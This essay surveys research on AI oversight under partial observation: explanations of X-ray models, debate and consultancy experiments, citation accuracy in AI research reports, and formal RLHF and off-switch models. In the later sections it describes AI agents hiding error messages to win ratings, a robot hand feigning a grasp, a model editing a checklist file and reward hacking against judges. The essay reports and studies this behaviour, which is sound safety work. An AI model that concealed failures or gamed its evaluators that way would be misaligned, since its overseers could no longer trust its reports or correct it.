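A model's stated uncertainty reveals nothing about the feature either, but a hospital can check its accuracy across many patients. If the AI gives 100 patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80 of them should have it. Stated uncertainty can help a doctor decide which cases deserve a second look. But the figure may be right on average and wrong for one group of patients, and a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident when it is wrong.

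People sometimes treat weak signals of reliability as proof. In the used-car experiment, some participants could see separately what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications. They followed the AI more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions disagreed, participants behaved as if they had not seen the disagreement.

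### Explanations for developers

Defenders of explanations can reply that experiments like Jabbour's test explanations on the wrong people. A doctor has a few minutes to judge one patient, whereas a developer can compare maps from thousands of images. If many of the maps highlight the area around chest drains, the developer can cover the drains and measure whether the model gets worse. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) develops a method for this kind of search and lists shortcuts that earlier researchers found, including drains, surgical ink on skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

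Developers can also use software to describe a model's clues in words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, trained a race classifier and collected the X-rays it had most confidently labelled white or Asian. Their system, RadDiff, then described how the two sets differed. For the white group, it mentioned medical devices, such as ports for giving drugs, and more signs of disease. For the Asian group, seven of its top ten descriptions were variations on normal-looking lungs. A radiologist can check such statements, for example by counting ports, but cannot check a diffuse glow on a heat map this way.

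But a difference between two sets of images only suggests what the classifier used. It may have relied on something that tends to accompany the ports instead of the ports themselves. RadDiff also makes mistakes. On a benchmark where radiologists had validated the answers, its top description was correct 47% of the time. Its findings would be more convincing if the researchers had removed the devices from the images and shown that the classifier got worse.

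Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, use counterfactual images to test diagnostic models for racial bias. They use software to redraw an X-ray as if the patient belonged to another racial group, while trying to keep the signs of disease the same, and check whether the diagnosis changes. In artificial test cases, this method flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. If 10 models in 100 were biased, it would flag about 10 biased models and 20 fair ones. A developer who can investigate all 30 might find this very useful, but a doctor could do little with the same warning about a single patient.

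I think the defenders are right that developers get more out of explanations than doctors do, but race is a hard case even for developers. Gichoya's team had the data, the models and plenty of time, and the heat maps still did not help them. Lotfinia and colleagues found the unequal false alarms by counting errors separately for each group, without explaining any model. They could do this at only two hospitals, because the other public chest X-ray collections they used do not include patients' race.

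## Judging answers about a text the judge has not read

The radiologists on Gichoya's team could not see race in an X-ray, however long they looked. People can read a long document, but the person who has to accept or reject a language model's answer about it may have time for only one page. The model can process hundreds of pages at once and answer within a minute or so.

Researchers imitate this situation with short stories. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story. In most versions, only the judge's advisers have read the story. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can measure how often the judge chooses it.

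### Debate, consultancy and verified quotations

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly old science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges can rarely work out the answers without reading the story. The researchers keep only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so random guessing would be right half the time.

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when.

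An adviser could also invent a passage, so in the later experiments software checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified only if the words match exactly. The judge can then be sure that a verified quotation is in the story, even though they never see the rest of it.

### From no benefit to 88%

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and pick out supporting passages. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question, with the story open but too little time to read it. The selected passages made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not.

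The team then added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 of its better judges five minutes per question. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) report in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that the judges were right about 72% of the time with arguments and 75% without, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups had the selected passages and could search the story themselves, which may be why the arguments did not help.

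In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story themselves. Most of the 19 participants were student debaters from New York University. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

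When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. The model quoted less than half as much as the humans had, often reused quotations, and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers' software kept the one it rated most persuasive. This time debate clearly helped both human and AI judges.

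| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Humans | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Humans | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges that could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between judging without help and judging with the text. The AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging for debate, because developers are likely to make models more persuasive whether or not they intend to.

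The result depended on the quotations. Khan and colleagues also tried debates with only arguments and debates with only quotations. The AI judges did worst with only arguments and best with only quotations. The arguments helped the adviser defending the wrong answer.

### When the adviser is usually right

Treating a modern AI system as a consultant who is wrong half the time understates its reliability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, but the model normally argues for the answer it reached itself.

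Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both versions with AI judges on nine tasks, including three in which the judge could not see the text. With assigned answers, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. On the hidden-text tasks, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help. But every judge did better still when it could read the text, so an organisation whose AI judge can take in the whole document should give it the document.

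When the adviser could choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always agreed would have been right equally often. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing the wrong answers but also made them reject more right ones, and their overall accuracy on these tasks fell.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an adviser gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Without an opponent, the judge rejects 4 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, and makes 87 correct decisions. With an opponent, the judge rejects 14 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and makes 82 correct decisions. Debate can thus reduce rubber-stamping (from 9 accepted errors to 4) but increase wrongful overrides (from 4 to 14). Here, debate is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

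It is less clear that the advisers need to argue with each other. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate adviser for each answer but the advisers do not reply to each other. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%.

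### Newer models and judges

Some researchers still use the QuALITY stories, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), but much of the work from 2026 uses other tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming and logic problems with nothing hidden. One model proposed a solution, and in the debates another model could agree or object. In three of five pairings of models, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after hearing only the proposer, and they rejected about as many right ones.

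In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also did less checking after a critic objected, and took the critic's word instead of verifying the objection. As in the earlier work, a single objection helped about as much as a longer exchange.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance.

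The 57.6% accuracy of Carro's judges is not much better than a coin flip, and far below the 88% of Khan's human judges. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different. But Carro's judges also had no verified quotations, which may explain part of the gap. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verifiable evidence, an adviser with the wrong answer could make up another story.

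Rhetoric can also mislead a judge, even without invented facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories they had not read. The debaters were told not to invent facts, but in most of the debates one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers used only four stories and kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

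How sure the judge is at the start also matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when an AI argued for a claim in conversation, it persuaded people who were unsure of the answer equally well whether the claim was true or false. Someone who has not read the document is usually unsure, and an ordinary conversation has no opponent to challenge the AI's argument.

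Debate may still be useful for training, where a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge that grades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model graded by a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems quickly learned to do this, but the same kind of model trained against a critic did not. The researchers warn that unless the critic is limited, it can learn to exploit the judge instead.

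### Three genuine quotations and a wrong answer

Return to the insurance clerk and the 900-page file. Suppose the storm was on 9 November and the roof is at 41 Mill Road. The AI system recommends refusing the claim because the damage is older than the storm, and supports this with three quotations:

- a surveyor's letter of 2 October, on page 214: "The rafters are rotten on both slopes."
- the insurer's own note of 20 October, on page 371: "Surveyor reports old damage to the roof."
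- a builder's estimate of 28 October, on page 402: "Replace rafters as described in the survey."

Software finds all three quotations word for word in the file. But page 655 contains another letter from the surveyor, dated 3 December: "My letter of 2 October describes number 14. The roof of number 41 was sound." The recommendation is therefore wrong, although every quotation is genuine.

A quotation proves that certain words are in the file. The recommendation also depends on nothing else in the file's 900 pages withdrawing those words, and no number of quotations can prove that. The three quotations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the note and the estimate both rely on the mistaken letter.

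Similarly, in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. In about half of the consultancies where the judge answered wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

An opponent in a debate would have a reason to look for page 655. If a capable opponent who has read the whole file finds nothing, that is some evidence that there is nothing to find. But the opponent may overlook the page too. In nearly half of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. If both advisers work from the same search results, and the search missed page 655, as a search for "rafters" or "rotten" would, neither can bring it up.

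Even an AI judge that has the full text is bad at noticing what an answer leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note about it. They compared the scores each judge gave to a flawed note and a correct version of it. The judges preferred the correct note 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

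Rewording the instructions did not solve this. The AI did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, so that it was checking for specific facts rather than trying to notice what was missing. The best version still found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. People may be better at this, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

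The clerk could use this method by asking specific questions about the file, such as "Did the surveyor ever correct or withdraw a letter?" If the answer is yes, the AI can quote the page for the clerk to check, but if it is no, the clerk still has to trust that the AI read everything.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Another approach is to divide the text into parts small enough for a person to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this with whole novels at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the entire book. People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were usually sensible, but only about 5% of them were as good as those written by humans.

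Suppose we divide a 100,000-word book into 100 sections of 1,000 words and summarise each in 100 words. We then put the summaries into ten groups of ten, so that each group has 1,000 words, and summarise each group in 100 words. The ten new summaries also total 1,000 words, and summarising them together gives a summary of the whole book.

A person can trace a doubtful sentence in the final summary back to the book by reading about 3,000 words, one step at each level. But checking all 111 steps would mean reading 111,000 words, which is more than the book. The method saves an overseer work only if several people share the checking or the overseer checks just a sample.

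Errors also accumulate with each step. If each step has a 95% chance of correctly passing on an important fact, the fact survives all three steps 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Later steps cannot recover a fact lost at the bottom, and reviewers higher up may not be able to see a mistake made there. A reviewer who compares the final summary with the ten summaries below it will find that they agree, even if one of those ten is wrong.

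Page 655 would probably disappear this way. Whoever summarises that part of the file does not know that the claim depends on this page, and might write "The surveyor corrects an address." Whoever writes the next level of summary may drop even that sentence as too minor, although nobody has made an obvious mistake.

AI research tools now work in a similar way. Some component programs search the web and summarise what they find, others write notes from those summaries, and a main program assembles a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open-source systems by comparing each component's sentences with what that component had received. A mistake could be an unsupported statement or a missing or incomplete citation. For copied extracts, it meant leaving out necessary context.

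| What the component does | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarises one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarises all the results of a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writes research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writes chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembles the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Working from one document at a time was fairly reliable, but combining documents was not. Between 4% and 6% of the extracts were genuine quotations that were misleading without their context, which is a small real-life version of the clerk's problem. Hirsch's figures come from an AI grader that agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so small differences mean little.

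In AI-Q, 84.7% of the mistakes in the finished reports began with the main program. About a third of that program's mistakes were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors. Hirsch and colleagues improved the citations somewhat by replacing the intermediate notes with extracts from the sources and telling the main program not to use uncited information. An overseer with little time should therefore probably start by comparing the final report with its sources.

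### Citations in AI research reports

A citation is weaker than a verified quotation, because it only points to a document that is supposed to support the sentence. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The answer could have cited its sources accurately in ten places, so its "thoroughness" is 4/10. Neither figure measures whether the answer left out a source that contradicts it.

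Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured this for 14 models. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
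| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Opening the link and glancing at the page is therefore a poor check. If we assume that every supporting page is on topic, finding that a page cited by GPT-5.4 is on topic raises the chance that it supports the claim only from 48% to about 51%. A receipt binding the claim to its source and to the run that produced it would show where the claim came from, but someone would still have to read the source to check that it supports the claim.

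An unsupported claim may be true even if its citation is wrong, but a reader with no other way to check the claim cannot tell. The AI grader also failed a citation if it was uncertain or if the page did not mention the fact. The researchers had adjusted the grader after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

Models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to do more research. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep separate. This makes oversight harder, because a report that cites many sources looks more trustworthy and takes longer to check.

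Stronger models have since replaced these, but they still overstate what their sources say. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested newer systems by asking whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Even when the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper nearly matched the question.

Asking the systems to check their own claims raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%. The systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones, leaving 14 claims, 9 of them correct.

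A person can also check a random sample of the citations. If half the citations in a long report are bad, ten random checks will all come back clean only about one time in a thousand. If only 5% are bad, all ten will come back clean about 60% of the time, and the person could easily approve a report whose one decisive citation is wrong.

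## Two formal models of an overseer who sees only part

A reader who approves a report with a bad citation makes one mistake, but that mistake can spread if developers use such verdicts to train the AI system. Researchers have studied this problem mathematically, using small invented cases in which every value is known. They have also modelled live approval, in which an AI system knows something its overseer doesn't and must decide whether to stop and ask.

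### Learning from ratings

Developers train many chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each example a score. The developers adjust the system to earn higher scores. This method is useful when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

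In an early failure from the same work, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so it only seemed to grasp it. The people rating the video could not judge the distance. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

The usual mathematics of RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Let *G*(*s*) be the return, the total value to the evaluator of everything that happened in a sequence of events *s*. The chance that the evaluator prefers *s* to another sequence *s*′ is then

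σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′))), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option. If β is 1 and *s* is worth 2 points more than *s*′, the evaluator picks *s* about 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, developers can use the formula in reverse to work out how much better one sequence is than another, which is all they need to find the best behaviour.

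In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) changed one assumption, so that the evaluator sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest.

### The hidden error message

In the main example, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The total value is 11 if CUDA installs and −4 if it fails.

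The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failed installation then leaves nothing in the log, and the total is −4 − *r*, where *r* is how much the evaluator minds the concealment. The main experiments use *r* = 1, so the total for a hidden failure is −5.

A log that mentions only the driver can therefore mean that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or that it hid a failure (worth −5). An evaluator who thinks these equally likely will value the log at −2. A log with an error message scores −4, so the evaluator rates the hidden failure above the visible one, although the hidden failure is worse.

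Lang and colleagues call the −2 the observed return, or *G*_obs, which is the return the evaluator expects given what they saw. Its difference from the true return is called the overestimation error if *G*_obs is higher and the underestimation error if it is lower. For the hidden failure, the evaluator overestimates the return by 3 points.

The table gives the average values of the agent's options in two of the cases the researchers tested. "Suspicion" is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the agent hid a failure, given a log that mentions only the driver.

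| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF picks the option with the highest apparent value. In the first case, the agent should try without hiding errors, but it learns to hide them. In the second, CUDA will almost certainly fail and the agent should stop, but it learns to try anyway because the evaluator is so suspicious of a short log that a visible failure looks better than no attempt.

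Hiding a failure earns a better rating than admitting it whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% here. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure of concealment would therefore train the agent to conceal. Above 83%, the agent stops hiding failures. But if CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should not try at all, and no level of suspicion will teach it that. An evaluator below the threshold teaches it to attempt the installation and hide any errors, and one above the threshold teaches it to attempt the installation openly. Like the reviewer who rejected actions at random, this evaluator needs better evidence, which it can't get by being stricter.

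### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two cases illustrate a general theorem. Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that RLHF selects with the behaviour that is truly best. If the selected behaviour looks better than the best behaviour and the evaluator overestimates it more, they call this deceptive inflation. If the selected behaviour is truly worse but the evaluator underestimates it less, they call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real performance to look good. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same view, at least one of these must be present whenever partial views lead RLHF to select a worse behaviour.

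The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so the gap between its two values must be larger. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the first case in the table, the gap grows from 0 to 1.5 because the evaluator now overestimates. In the second, it grows from −5.4 to 0 because the evaluator no longer underestimates.

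Here, a behaviour is "deceptive" if training has favoured it because it leaves the evaluator with a false belief, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

Overjustification is less sinister, since the evaluator ends up better informed. The paper gives the analogy of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. Spending the whole hour on the details of the work would impress the adviser more but leave no time to plan.

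Another example in the paper shows that trust can be as harmful as suspicion. The agent is supposed to install the NumPy package, and a successful installation adds nothing to the log by default. The agent can also choose a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, an evaluator who thinks no output means success more than 30% of the time teaches the agent to skip the installation. A less trusting evaluator teaches the agent to produce the long log. Installing NumPy without the long log would be best, but neither evaluator teaches this, because skipping the installation leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure.

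In theory, an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves in every situation could give correct feedback without seeing any log, by working out how well the agent does on average. This is an idealised version of relying on a track record. In practice, evaluators don't know the agent's behaviour this well, and training keeps changing it.

### Evidence from real training

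The installation experiments used a simulated evaluator and a handful of possible actions, so they confirm the algebra but can't show how often real systems behave this way. Other work comes closer to real conditions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, summarise three experiments from 2024:

- Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated overseer who could not tell whether it had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost.
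- Denison and colleagues showed a language model changing a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete.
- Wen and colleagues used human evaluators with limited time or skill. Trained models misled them into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

Wen's experiment is the most relevant to ordinary oversight because the evaluators were real people. But they struggled partly because they lacked time or competence, whereas the evaluator in the installation example has plenty of time and still can't see the error. The theorem applies to both cases as long as the evaluator's belief depends only on what they saw, but the remedies differ. A longer deadline might have helped Wen's evaluators, but it wouldn't recover the discarded message in the installation example.

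### Correcting for what the evaluator could not see

If developers knew what evaluators believed, they could try to correct for it. For example, if an evaluator praises the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, developers who knew this could credit the praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

Lang and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer the true values from the ratings. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratings depend only on their average value, which is 11. That average fits the true values, 11 for each case, but it also fits 1 for a success with error messages left on and 21 for one with them switched off. A training program that settled on the second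 pair would teach the agent to switch error messages off, and more ratings of the same kind would never correct it.

The paper calls this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. If we can add a nonzero function *G*′ to the true return *G* without changing what the evaluator expects from any log, then *G* and *G* + *G*′ produce the same ratings, and we can't use the ratings to tell them apart. Sometimes no such function exists. In the NumPy example, the ratings of the other logs determine the missing values, so there is no ambiguity. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the goal.

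The researchers tested this correction in four cases, the two in the table and two with NumPy. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. The corrected version found it in three and still hid the errors in the fourth. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck because, according to the theory, ambiguity remained in that case too.

A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a list of an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore propose modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the features. They do not vary enough if, for example, the evaluator always believes either that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball or that it did neither. The ratings then show only the combined value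 of grasping and lifting, not the value of each. The model of the evaluator need not be exact, as long as it can represent the evaluator's actual beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

*RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a user may see everything an AI did and still misjudge the consequences. It proposes simulating those consequences so that the feedback reflects hindsight. This helps with a bad recommendation whose effects appear later, but it would help with a hidden error only if the simulation revealed the error.

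Developers can also fully inspect some cases and use partial views, which take fewer resources, for the rest, or they can try to get the AI model to report information it has.

### A monitor that reads the full record

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor alongside the agent, because a stronger agent can learn to get around a monitor that stays the same during training. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and either accuses it of deception or reports that it found none. A separate AI model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim against the record. Li, Liu and colleagues do not try to model the evaluator's beliefs, because they argue that nobody can write down such beliefs for open-ended work in ordinary language.

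The verifier gives the monitor 1 point for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception and −1 for anything else, including a false accusation. Developers subtract a multiple of this score from the agent's reward. In the first installation case, hiding errors looks 1 point better on average than trying openly (4.5 against 3.5), and the agent has a failure to hide half the time. A penalty of more than 2 points for each hidden failure would make trying openly the better choice. If the monitor caught only half of the hidden failures, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

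The verifier can make mistakes too. If its average score is always within half a point of the correct score, an honest report still earns the monitor more on average than a false one. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for both the agent and the monitor, if the penalty is large enough.

They tested the method on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in role-playing, question-answering and online-shopping tasks. It reduced deception in the role-playing task 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. The advantage persisted when a notably weaker model monitored a stronger agent, which is encouraging because human overseers are likely to be weaker than the agents they monitor.

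The monitor mainly helps when the evidence exists but the evaluator has no time to read it. In the installation example, the error message is gone, but a full record would still contain the command that discarded it, and a monitor could find that command. If the agent's camera never showed the gap between the hand and the ball, reading the whole record would not reveal it.

### A robot that knows the shelf is broken

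In live approval, the overseer judges a single action before it happens. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's depth cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will probably bring the stack down. The operator on the floor can't see this and knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30% of the time.

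| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 80% | 0% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |

On average, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is broken. The operator therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she lets it go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a broken bracket above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

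The robot can ask for a review, but the delay means a loss of 100. In this model, the operator can intervene only if it asks. If she treats the request as routine, she still thinks the chance of a hazard is 30% and approves. The robot can work this out, so it doesn't ask. The stack falls, even though neither of them was careless and both wanted the same result.

Now suppose that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and that the operator knows this. She can then infer from the request that the bracket is broken, without understanding the sensor data. Her estimate of the probability of a break rises from 30% to 100%, the expected value of the grab falls from +49 to −840, and she stops it.

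The robot must still judge whether the interruption is worthwhile, because it doesn't know how much the operator cares about safety compared with speed. In the example, it assigns a 50% chance to her having the values in the table. Otherwise, she would want the grab to go ahead even with a broken bracket. Asking about a known hazard then gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of proposals are hazardous, the average gain over never asking is 96 per proposal. Asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. If they were rarer, the robot would ask less often, but each request would be just as useful.

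A request is informative only if the robot doesn't make it every time. Tong assumes that the robot is never wrong about the shelf, but we can use the same payoffs to calculate the effect of false alarms. Suppose the robot also asks about some sound shelves, and an operator with the values in the table stops every grab it asks about. If the robot asks about 10% of sound shelves, the gain falls from 96 to about 74. At about 44%, the lost time and lost good picks cancel the gain.

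An operator who ignores requests can eventually learn from experience. If the robot keeps proposing the same grab from a broken shelf, she will probably change her mind after one or two attempts, because 90% of them end in an accident that she can see. She can learn the same thing from a request without an accident, but only if she reacts at once. If she takes the request into account only from the next proposal, the first grab still goes ahead. Tong leaves open which combination of waiting and asking is best over many rounds.

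The same payoffs could describe a chief executive supervising a coding agent that has found a flaw in the login system. The executive sees only complaints and failed logins, and would have to know that a request for review means something is wrong.

### When a helpful AI does not wait

Tong's robot acts without asking because it expects the operator to ignore the request. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI assistant may act without asking even when the human is perfectly rational and responds to everything the assistant does. The paper extends a 2017 game in which the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI that is unsure what the human wants always does well to wait and let the human decide. In the new game, each side has information that the other lacks.

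In the main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer has. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves. The average result over the four combinations is 1.

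Now suppose the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any request is about modern code, so they refuse it on version 1.0 and approve it on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, the best the two can do without messages. The assistant still sometimes runs old code on version 2.0, which the person would have refused if they had known. The assistant, which has no interest in its own survival, avoids being switched off because asking selectively makes its requests more informative.

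In this example, if the assistant can add one word, "old" or "modern", the person can make every decision correctly, and the average rises to 2. In general, the AI loses nothing by always waiting if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything it knows. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it loses nothing by never waiting.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait for approval less. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the person learns the exact version of the operating system instead of only its first digit. The average result improves, but the assistant now waits for approval with only one of the two types of code instead of both. In another example, giving the assistant less information also makes it wait less.

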